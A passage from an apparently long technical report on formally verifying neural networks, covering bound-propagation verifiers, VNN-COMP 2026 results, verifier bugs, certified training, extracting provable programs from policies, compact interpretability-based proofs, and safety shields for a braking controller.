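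CROWN, introduced in 2018, is a method of this kind, and the verifier α,β-CROWN builds on it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the verifier's main additions to CROWN. The α part adjusts the bounds by gradient ascent to make them as tight as possible. The β part brings the condition that defines each case, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0, into the bound for that case. Graphics processors can run these calculations for many cases at once.

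Some other verifiers, such as CORA and PyRAT, use zonotopes. A zonotope is a set of values described by a centre and a list of directions in which the values can move together. In the small network, interval arithmetic allows the two sums to take any pair of values in a square with sides of length 4. The zonotope is a diamond with half that area, because it takes into account that both sums depend on the same x1 and x2.

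A verifier can also split the inputs. If x2 lies between 0 and 0.5, the ranges of the two sums shrink, the lines fit the ReLU graphs more closely, and the bound on y falls to 2.3. For x2 between 0.5 and 1, the bound is 2.4. Changing the sign of x2 swaps the two neurons, so the same bounds hold for negative x2, and four boxes are enough to prove the property without splitting any neuron. Splitting inputs works well for networks with few inputs. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each one would produce 2^3,072 boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ones.

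The learned braking controller suits the method because it has only two inputs, speed and distance. One box of inputs covers speeds from 19 to 20 m/s and distances from 26 to 27 m. The most demanding state in this box is 20 m/s at 26 m, where the controller has to brake at about 4 m/s² or harder. If a verifier can show that the network commands at least that much braking throughout the box, every command there meets the specification. This check is stricter than necessary. A car at 19 m/s with 27 m to go needs only 24.95 m to accelerate safely for one period, so a network that accelerates there is safe but fails the check. Smaller boxes reduce this problem but require more verifier runs. At the edge of the invariant, the specification allows only full braking, so a trained network has to command it at every such state.

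### Why the cost can double

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so twenty can produce about a million cases and fifty about 10^15. In practice, good bounds remove most of these cases, but theory suggests that no method will always avoid this growth.

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete, which puts it in the same class as Boolean satisfiability. A network can encode a Boolean formula using inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The clause "A or not B or C" becomes the neuron ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The outputs of all such neurons add up to zero exactly when every clause is true. Requiring ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) to be zero, and likewise for every other input, excludes in-between values such as A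 = 0.5, since the expression is zero only when A is 0 or 1. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether both conditions can be met at once would also solve Boolean satisfiability quickly.

According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), this hardness is why verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, which means they leave some true properties unproved. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and many networks that people train in practice are easier to verify.

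The 2017 paper also introduced a solver called Reluplex and tested it on 45 networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for possible advice, such as turning left or doing nothing. One of the ten properties is that the network does not indicate "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such properties are more informative than most because they cover a class of situations that a pilot would recognise.

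Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 cases. Ladner and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per case, three verifiers solved all 186. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

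The ACAS Xu networks are now one of the easier tests in VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 verifiers. The organisers ran them on rented machines of equal cost, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, used one graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. The regular track had 3,373 cases, each with a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

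That figure depends heavily on the mix of cases. Nearly a third involve tiny sentence classifiers with 128 hidden neurons, and α,β-CROWN solved every one. Without them its share is 91 percent. Its results on six groups of networks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per case | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Suitable advice for a range of situations | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
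| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for every point in a box around a sentence's variants | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label for all nearby images | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label for all nearby images | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
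| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label for all nearby images | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

"Solved" cases include refuted ones, so the traffic-sign classifiers count as 80 percent solved although α,β-CROWN proved none of the desired properties for them. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many neurons remain undecided over the region. If only one pixel changes, most neurons in even a very large network may stay decided. The proposers also selected some of the cases. For the CIFAR-100 classifiers, they removed images that the basic CROWN method could already verify, so the remaining ones are harder than average.

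SuperSimple, an entry that searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never splits, solved 46 percent of the regular cases. Its author built it as a baseline, and the result suggests what users could expect from a simple, lightweight tool.

Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 cases. Stanley Bak, one of the competition's organisers, and Doug Wehbe created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes and branch and bound, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results from it. An AI system can evidently now write a competitive verifier. However, the competition does not yet require verifiers to supply proofs that a separate program can check, so a user who relies on Vibecheck's proofs is trusting AI-written code.

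### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks of similar size. Their attention mechanism multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, then uses an exponential function to turn the resulting scores into weights. Splitting these operations into two cases, as a verifier does with a ReLU, does not make them linear, so the verifier has to divide their input ranges into smaller pieces and bound each operation on each piece.

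The vision transformers in the competition are very small, with two or three layers and three attention heads. The α,β-CROWN team proposed them and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They classify about 60 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. In each test case, each colour value may change by at most one brightness level, or 1/255 of its full range, which people cannot see. α,β-CROWN proved 61.5 percent of these cases within the 100-second limit.

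Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The proofs may be correct, but the competition could not confirm them because the proposers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the verifier Marabou also reported 100 percent on a vision-transformer benchmark in 2023. That result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

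The largest published proofs about language models cover only parts of the network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of the attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and also reports results for the second layer of the larger GPT-2 medium. At a perturbation radius of 0.001, its zonotope-based method proved 47.9 percent of the properties it tried in GPT-2's second layer, while CROWN proved 0.2 percent. On GPT-2, CROWN also did worse than plain interval arithmetic, which it outperforms on small models.

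These results don't prove any limit on which word GPT-2 produces next, let alone that its answers are true or harmless. Many current language models have over a thousand times as many parameters, and direct bound propagation is a long way from proving properties of their output. Some researchers hope to get further by first working out the mechanism a network uses and then proving something about that mechanism.

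### When the verifier is wrong

A counterexample is easier to trust than a verdict that the property holds, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. The verdict usually comes with nothing to check, so a bug in the verifier can produce a wrong verdict that nobody notices.

Zhou and colleagues looked for such bugs by training networks with hidden faults. They chose an input close to a correctly classified example and trained the network to misclassify it, but only by a small margin. They also trained the network to make this counterexample hard to find with the usual searches. A verifier that reports such a network as robust must be wrong. They hid 206 counterexamples in 26 networks and found bugs in the well-established verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

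In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on networks that are robust by construction. In one design, the first layers give exactly the same output for every input in the region being checked. The network's final output is therefore also constant there, however large and complicated the later layers are, so any counterexample a verifier reports is false. The tests revealed an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers.

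The 2026 competition included 60 cases, some with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result on these cases, although its own team had proposed them. NeuralSAT had eight, and 94 across the regular track. The organisers also count missing counterexamples as incorrect results, so their count overstates the number of false proofs. An incorrect result loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, so teams have a strong reason to report "unknown" when they are unsure.

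Rounding causes a subtler difficulty. On 50 properties of an adaptive cruise controller, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property has both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised neither result, probably because a counterexample that breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but does not count against a verifier that proved the property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a proof for exact arithmetic can fail to hold when a real computer runs the network.

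General-purpose tools for verifying software are not a safe substitute. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran seven of them on 912 problems with neural-network code, for up to 15 minutes each. Most runs ended without an answer. Of the 970 definite answers, 213 were wrong, which is 22 percent of those answers and 3 percent of all verdicts. All the wrong answers came from three of the tools.

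Some entries in the competition are not designed to prove everything they report. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for the extreme outputs, and may report that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, has an optional method for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Anyone judging a claim of verification therefore needs to know which method produced it as well as which tool.

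The lasting remedy is for the verifier to supply a certificate. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition, and *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) has begun to use Lean to check such certificates for bound propagation.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

A builder who controls the training can make the proof easier. For example, the builder could replace the small network from the start of this section with y = 2·ReLU(x1). The maximum would still be 2, but interval arithmetic would now give 2 without lines or splitting. However, the new network computes a different function. At x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, it gives 0 instead of 1.

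Certified training makes a trade of this kind automatically. Ordinary training penalises a network for errors on the training images. Adversarial training also searches for a slightly changed image that the network gets wrong and penalises that error, which makes the network more robust but does not prove that it is robust. Certified training with interval bounds applies interval arithmetic to the whole box of images around each training image and penalises the worst output the intervals allow. The weights then shift towards values for which more neurons are decided and the bounds are tight. Because interval bounds are so loose, this also penalises networks that are robust but hard to analyse.

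Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, which combines the adversarial and interval penalties. The verifier α,β-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer.

| Test set and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
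|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Good classifiers trained in the ordinary way exceed 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because they usually have other designs, but it suggests a loss of around ten percentage points at a radius of 2/255 and nearly forty at 8/255, which is still a small change to a picture. For many products, a drop to 57 percent would be worse than having no proof.

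The wide network at 2/255 is slightly more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy. It isn't necessarily less robust, because if every undecided image were robust, certified accuracy would be 72.62 percent for the standard network and 74.61 percent for the wide one. The extra neurons made the proofs harder, and certified accuracy depends partly on the verifier's time limit.

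The loss of accuracy may be avoidable in principle. Under the universal approximation theorem, neural networks can imitate a very wide range of functions. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes results that extend this theorem to networks that interval arithmetic can verify. A suitable network therefore exists, but the known construction probably needs exponentially many neurons, and the theorem doesn't show how to find a small one by training.

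### Reading a claim of "verified robust"

Suppose a company says its image classifier is "verified robust" and cites the first row of the table above as evidence. Of the 10,000 test images, the network misclassifies 1,646 even when they are unaltered. It classifies another 6,604 correctly, and no change within the radius can alter the answer. It also classifies 1,092 others correctly, but some allowed change to each produces a wrong answer. The verifier ran out of time on the remaining 658. "Verified robust" is therefore accurate for about two thirds of the test images. If a company doesn't report this share, its claim might rest on a handful of favourable examples.

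The share must also come from the whole test set or a random sample of it. The 200 CIFAR-100 cases in the competition do not qualify because the proposers left out the easy ones. A company could similarly raise its share by leaving out hard cases.

The radius matters as much as the share. A radius of 2/255 allows a change of two brightness levels, as in the earlier pedestrian example, so the proof does not cover fog, glare or a sticker on a sign. The range can also be tiny when the changes are described more naturally. One group of networks in the competition recognises objects in a room while the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 93 of 100 cases, but the movements in those cases are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

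A region can also include inputs that never occur. For the sentence classifiers, a language model converts a sentence and its rewordings into lists of numbers, and the region is the smallest box that contains those lists. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 662 of 1,080 boxes. Some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence, so they do not show that a user could fool the classifier. A proof for a box is still useful, but it covers only rewordings whose numbers fall inside the box.

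The proofs cover only particular test images, and the certified accuracy is only a statistical estimate for other images of the same kind. A guarantee for a new image requires running the verifier on it. Even then, the result shows that the answer is stable but not that it is right, because nobody has labelled the image. A verifier that takes minutes per image is too slow for a car that processes many images a second. Properties like those of ACAS Xu or the braking controller avoid this problem, because a single proof made in advance covers a whole range of speeds and distances.

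Finally, a proof applies only to one set of weights. Ugare (2025) points out in *Provably reliable machine learning systems* that verification normally has to start over whenever developers modify the network, and he develops methods that reuse earlier work. If a company retrains its classifier every month, any claim about a proved property should name the version that the verifier analysed.

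## Replacing the network with a program that can be proved correct

A builder who can't prove enough about a trained network can leave it out of the finished product. Training, or some other search, finds a good way to behave, and a short program then carries it out. Only the program has to be proved correct, so it doesn't matter how hard the network is to analyse. This follows Dijkstra's advice to write only programs from a class that people know how to verify. The hard part is finding such a program that performs nearly as well as the network.

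### Synthesising a braking program

Suppose the braking program must have this form:

```
if v ≤ 20 and d ≥ α·v + β
then accelerate at 2 m/s²
else brake at 8 m/s²
```

A form with gaps for a synthesizer to fill is called a sketch. Here the gaps are the two numbers α and β. The specification allows a car at speed v to accelerate only if d is at least R(v), where:

```
R(v) = v²/16 + 0.125·v + 0.0125
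```

Full braking is always safe, so the program is correct if it never accelerates when d is below R(v). Counterexample-guided synthesis finds suitable values by alternately guessing and checking them.

The synthesizer might start with α = 1 and β = 0, so the program accelerates whenever the distance in metres is at least the speed in metres per second. An SMT solver then searches for a state where the invariant d ≥ v²/16 holds and the program accelerates even though d is below R(v). It could return v = 20 and d = 26. The car then has room to stop, but it needs 27.5125 m to accelerate safely.

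The synthesizer now requires 20α + β to be at least 27.5125. It keeps β at zero and tries α = 1.375625, the smallest value that satisfies this. The solver returns the counterexample v = 0 and d = 0. A car standing at the line satisfies the invariant, but the program would make it accelerate and cross the line by a centimetre in the first period. Since R(0) is 0.0125, β must be at least 0.0125. The smallest threshold that meets both requirements has α = 1.375 and β = 0.0125, and the solver finds no counterexample to it.

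The length of the loop depends on how much the synthesizer learns from each counterexample. If it had learned only that the program must brake when travelling at 20 m/s with 26 m to go, its next guess could have failed at 26.1 m, and the loop might have run for a long time. Instead, it used the distance required at that speed, which ruled out all such guesses at once.

Two counterexamples were enough because R is convex, which means that its graph bends upwards and lies below any chord, the straight line between two of its points. The program's threshold is the chord from v = 0 to v = 20. Subtracting one from the other gives:

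```
(1.375·v + 0.0125) − R(v) = v·(20 − v)/16
```

The right-hand side is never negative for speeds from 0 to 20 m/s, and above 20 m/s the program always brakes, which completes the proof.

The same expression shows the drawback of using such a simple program. At 10 m/s the program requires 13.76 m before it will accelerate, although 7.51 m would be enough. A longer search would not find a lower straight-line threshold, because any safe one must be at least R(0) at one end and R(20) at the other, so it can't be lower than this one at any speed in between.

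If the program takes a richer form, with the threshold 0.75·v + 0.0125 up to 10 m/s and 2·v − 12.4875 above that, the largest excess falls from 6.25 m to 1.56 m, but the program and the proof each need one more case. The builder could also write R(v) itself into the program and have no excess, but only because the formula is known from physics. For most tasks that people train networks to do, nobody has such a formula, so the program's behaviour has to come from another source.

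### Imitating a trained network

One way to get a program that can be proved correct is to extract it from a network that already performs the task. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, and researchers often train networks as policies by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that turns such a network into a decision tree. The tree is a series of comparisons, such as whether a ball is left of a certain point, that ends in an action. Each path through the tree is a short list of inequalities, which SMT solvers handle well.

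VIPER runs the current tree, records the situations it reaches and looks up what the network would do in each. It then trains a new tree on all the examples so far and repeats. It needs examples from the tree's runs because the tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't, which lead to situations the network never reaches. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm. In the Atari game Pong, this produced a 769-node tree with a perfect score, while an earlier method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes for the same score.

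Bastani and colleagues had no mathematical model of Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree would always win. They did have a model of a simplified game in which a ball bounces around a screen and a paddle guards the bottom edge. A tree with 31 nodes played this game perfectly in tests. To prove that the tree never loses, they tried to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps.

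The SMT solver Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this by adding one comparison at the top of the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer, though the longer paddle changes the game rather than the program. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The original network did not fail on this counterexample, so imitation had probably introduced the fault. But Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether the network failed elsewhere.

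They also measured how far the inputs in Atari Pong could change without changing the chosen action. The measurement took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a network playing the same game, Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds per state for four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Newer network verifiers are much faster than Reluplex, so the gap has probably narrowed.

Trees can become large. VIPER needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to control the half-cheetah, a simulated running animal. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot follow the decisions of such deep trees. A solver can still check them, but if it finds a counterexample, a person will find the tree much harder to repair than one with 31 nodes.

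Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, produced ordinary programs instead of trees. They trained a network to drive in the racing simulator TORCS and then searched for a program that imitated it. Their sketch let the program switch between PID controllers, standard controllers that respond to the current error, its recent total and its rate of change. Without the sketch, 12 hours of searching produced no program that could finish a race. The search also failed if it used only situations from the network's own laps. One resulting program controls acceleration in three lines, using two of the 29 available sensors.

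The programs were slower than the network, averaging 61.56 seconds a lap instead of 54.27 on an easy track, and 158.87 seconds instead of 109.66 on a harder one. But they finished races on all four tracks they had not been trained on, while the network crashed on every one within 1.6 to 3.2 km. This suggests that simplicity can help a policy generalise. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) re-examines TORCS and other standard tests, and argues that they understate this advantage.

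Verma and colleagues then proved a smoothness property, meaning that if recent engine-speed readings change by less than a stated amount, the acceleration command can't change by more than 0.49. They also proved a limit on the commands, but it was of little use because the simulator already cuts them off at much smaller values. They did not prove that the car stays on the track, which would require a mathematical model of the car and the track.

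*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts with such a model and combines imitation with the loop used for the braking program. The synthesizer searches for a program that behaves like the network and meets a safety specification, using counterexamples to guide each new attempt. It also finds an invariant for the safety proof. The system then runs the network and switches to the program only when the network's action could break the invariant.

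### Reading a program out of the weights

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) looks inside the network, whereas imitation uses the network as a source of examples. Its method, MIPS, trains a recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and carries forward a set of numbers called its hidden state. MIPS finds a very small network that makes no errors in testing, then simplifies the network's weights without changing what it computes. Finally, it looks for clusters in the hidden states and searches for short formulas that describe how the network moves between them.

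For a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters, which correspond to two bits. One bit is the digit to output and the other is the carry. MIPS turned this into a program with two main lines:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, b is the carry from the previous position, and next_a is the output digit. The symbol ^ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Trying all eight combinations shows that b + c + d always equals next_a + 2·next_b, which is what adding one column should do. Induction over the columns then proves that the program is right for numbers of any length. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this with the program verifier Dafny, although they did part of the work by hand.

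The simplification step makes the resulting program much easier to read. For example, one network learned to add the last five numbers in a list. Without simplification, MIPS produced a program that had no obvious purpose and used starting values such as 198, −11 and 483. With simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS found correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The tasks were simple, and Michaud and colleagues had already discarded any that their networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS failed when a network's hidden states were too noisy to sort into exact values, or when the network stored information as a continuous quantity, as it did when finding the most frequent number in a list.

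Later work applies the idea to transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates them into RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. It extracted programs for sorting a list and for copying a list that has no repeated symbols. The copying program finds where the current symbol occurred earlier and outputs the symbol that followed it. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, by studying transformers by hand, but this method recovered it automatically. *Weights to Code* (2026) also aims to produce readable programs that people can verify, starting from a specially designed model called the Discrete Transformer.

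Translating a network into code is much easier if the network was written as a program. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes networks whose weights language models wrote directly, without training. GPT-6 Astra wrote one that plays the game Breakout well and uses only 4 percent of the available weights. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not write a strong Breakout network itself, translated Astra's network into Python code that matched it in every game state. A network trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, used nearly all its weights, and most of them were small. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a language model could translate an ordinary trained network.

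### Having a language model write the policy

A language model can also write the policy as a program without copying a network. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) uses a model that can interpret images to write programs, examine how they behave and propose improvements, while an evolutionary search develops the better programs. On two standard control tasks, the programs performed about as well as networks trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method.

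In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write Python programs for six Atari games. In Pong, one program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. After receiving a record of the game, the model changed the target to where the ball would be five steps later and made the paddle follow it more closely. The score rose from −8 to +18. With at most 20 model calls per run, the best programs beat PPO networks trained for 20 million steps on three of the six games and scored lower on the other three.

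Revisions often made the programs worse. In 72 percent of the 360 episodes, the program scored below the best earlier one in the same run, so the system had to keep the best version rather than the latest. All the revised programs ran without crashing, so checking that the code runs would not have found the errors, which were in how the programs played.

Ahmed and colleagues also changed the physics of another game, Flappy Bird. In three of the five cases where the program could no longer keep the bird alive, adjusting only its numbers fully restored its performance. Reversing gravity required a different program. The braking program can be adjusted in the same way. If worn brakes reduce b from 8 to 6 m/s², its form still works, but α and β have to increase and the solver has to check them again.

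In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, working as a coding agent, read the simulator's source code to learn how it worked, wrote a policy as a program and revised it after trial runs. These programs beat standard reinforcement learning without a world model on 15 of 16 tasks. On a task that required opening a locked door in a small grid world, the agent reached an 80 percent success rate after 1,789 trial steps, while DreamerV3, which learns its own world model, needed 400,000. The comparison favours the agent because it could read in the code what the other methods had to learn from experience.

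Many of the resulting rules are easy to understand. In a battle from the game StarCraft, one type of unit retreats if an enemy comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 just after it has attacked. A solver could check such a rule, using the source code that the agent read as an exact model of the environment. The researchers measured scores but did not attempt any proofs. An exact model of this kind would not be available for a real road, which has no source code.

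Policies written in Python are not always short or easy to verify. For the half-cheetah, the agent could learn only from recorded examples. Given 10,000 recorded steps, it wrote a policy based on kernel ridge regression, a statistical method that usually computes each output as a weighted sum over many stored examples. Proving a property of thousands of nonlinear terms may be no easier than proving it of a neural network.

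### How much performance is lost

The loss from replacing a network varies greatly between tasks:

| Task | Trained network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong, score (Bastani and colleagues) | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, score (Bastani and colleagues) | 4,189 | 4,014 |
| Easier TORCS track, lap time (Verma and colleagues) | 54.27 s | 61.56 s |
| Harder TORCS track, lap time (Verma and colleagues) | 109.66 s | 158.87 s |
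| Running and walking from recorded data, average score (Zhang, Cui and colleagues) | 80.6 | 59.9 |
| Robot hand from recorded data, average score (Zhang, Cui and colleagues) | 34.8 | 17.4 |
| Kitchen tasks from recorded data, average score (Zhang, Cui and colleagues) | 54.4 | 90.2 |

In the last three rows, the network is the best of six standard methods on average. The programs do well when a task breaks down into clear steps, such as opening a cupboard and then moving a kettle. They do worse when many joints must move together precisely, because a good policy then depends on many small adjustments that are hard to express as a few rules. The half-cheetah tree lost only about 4 percent, but it needed thousands of nodes.

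For a safety-critical product, a slower lap may be acceptable in exchange for a proof, but a robot hand that performs half as well may be useless. The builder also has to compare the program with a network that has a checked program around it, because the second design can keep more of the network's performance.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Understanding how a network works can help even if the network stays in use. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the algorithms that trained networks use internally. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, then proved a lower limit on the accuracy of each one.

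In each proof, a program calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument shows that, for any weights, this bound can't exceed the true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The simplest method runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This takes about 2^47 operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent.

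To shorten the calculation, the researchers first worked out what the networks do. The attention mechanism gives each number a weight, and raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. A 50 therefore gets nearly 500 times the weight of a 45. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output.

Because attention takes a weighted average, if the network answers all of a certain set of simpler inputs correctly, it must also answer the original input correctly. For the input 12, 7, 50, 31, the simpler inputs keep the largest number, 50, and the final number, 31, and fill the other places using at most one further value from the input, such as 12 or 7. Checking only the simpler inputs takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than before, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.31 percent.

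The shortest proofs use more of the explanation, replacing parts of the network with simple approximations and allowing for the largest error this could cause. They need about 2^21 operations, but the best of them proves only 70.2 percent accuracy on average. The networks' actual accuracy is unchanged, so the drop comes entirely from what the explanation leaves out. Proofs were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations as well as networks.

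Gross and colleagues identified a serious obstacle to using the method on larger networks. Each approximation leaves a small error with no recognisable pattern. In practice these errors largely cancel out, but unless researchers can explain why, they have to assume in the proof that the errors combine in the worst possible way. In one case, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. That network had only one layer, and errors can grow further with each layer added.

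The theorem is also weaker than the one needed for the braking controller. It guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.31 percent, so the network could be wrong on nearly one input in twenty, and the theorem does not identify which ones.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have since obtained useful proofs for a transformer trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and for networks trained on related mathematical operations. More detailed explanations again gave better limits. However, people wrote all these proofs by hand, which the paper considers the main obstacle to extending them to larger models. It proposes deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's internal activity as a combination of simpler features. That could automate part of the explanation, but errors would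 still accumulate.

### Vision and language

Nobody knows a short program that can match a trained network at recognising pedestrians or answering questions, and there may not be one. A language model that can name the capital of every country must store those names in some form, and any program that replaces it needs them too. A long program can still be easy to verify if its structure is simple, as in a table of capitals. But most of what people want from a language model has no exact specification, so even if the replacement program were readable, someone would still have to decide what to prove about it.

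Much of the evidence for replacing networks comes from programs that do no perception themselves. The decision tree for Atari Pong reads the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which other software extracts from the image. The TORCS programs read sensors, and the Atari programs in *Code to Control* read a list of objects. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most proofs need a model of the environment in such terms anyway. But the perception software remains unproved. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s may be 20 m from an obstacle that its camera network reports as 30 m away. The braking program then accelerates, as its proof allows, and the car hits the obstacle.

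The result closest to language comes from BabyAI, a set of tasks in which an agent follows short written instructions in a grid world. Given the tasks' source code but no example runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that succeeded in every test episode of all six tasks. The best network trained on the full set of examples averaged 65 percent. But the source code defines every possible instruction and what counts as carrying it out. Ordinary language has no such definition, so the result supports replacing a network with a program only for small, fixed sets of commands.

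Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expect progress in automated theorem proving and mechanistic interpretability to make provably safe AI increasingly routine. Theorem proving has progressed quickly since then, as the proofs about Signal's code show. Interpretability has produced much less that a builder could use in place of a network. Tegmark and the other researchers behind MIPS describe it as a modest first step, and its tasks needed hidden states of at most 81 numbers. The programs extracted from transformers in 2026 copy and sort short lists. There is no example yet of the method working on vision or language, though these results don't show that it can't.

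Their other reply is that the network need not be replaced, because people can require even an inscrutable AI system to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. This applies the idea behind proof-carrying code to actions. For the braking controller, the network could recommend accelerating, and a checker would only have to confirm that d is at least R(v), which takes a few operations however large the network is. This helps much less with a chatbot's medical advice, because the checker has no exact specification to use.

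## Surrounding the network with checked code

A car driven by an unverified network can still be proved safe if a shield, a piece of checked code, replaces the network's unsafe commands before they reach the brakes. The proof covers only the shield and the physics, so retraining the network doesn't invalidate it. The car also keeps most of the network's driving skill, because the shield changes commands only when the car is close to the limit of safe operation.

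### A shield for the braking controller

Every T = 0.1 seconds the shield reads d and v and receives a command c from the network, which is an acceleration in m/s². It then runs this code:

```
if v + c·T ≥ 0
then needed := v·T + c·T²/2 + (v + c·T)²/(2b)
else needed := v²/(−2c)

if −b ≤ c ≤ a and d ≥ needed
then send c to the car
else send −b to the car
```

The first formula for "needed" is the acceleration condition from the specification, with c in place of a. The second covers commands that stop the car before the period ends.

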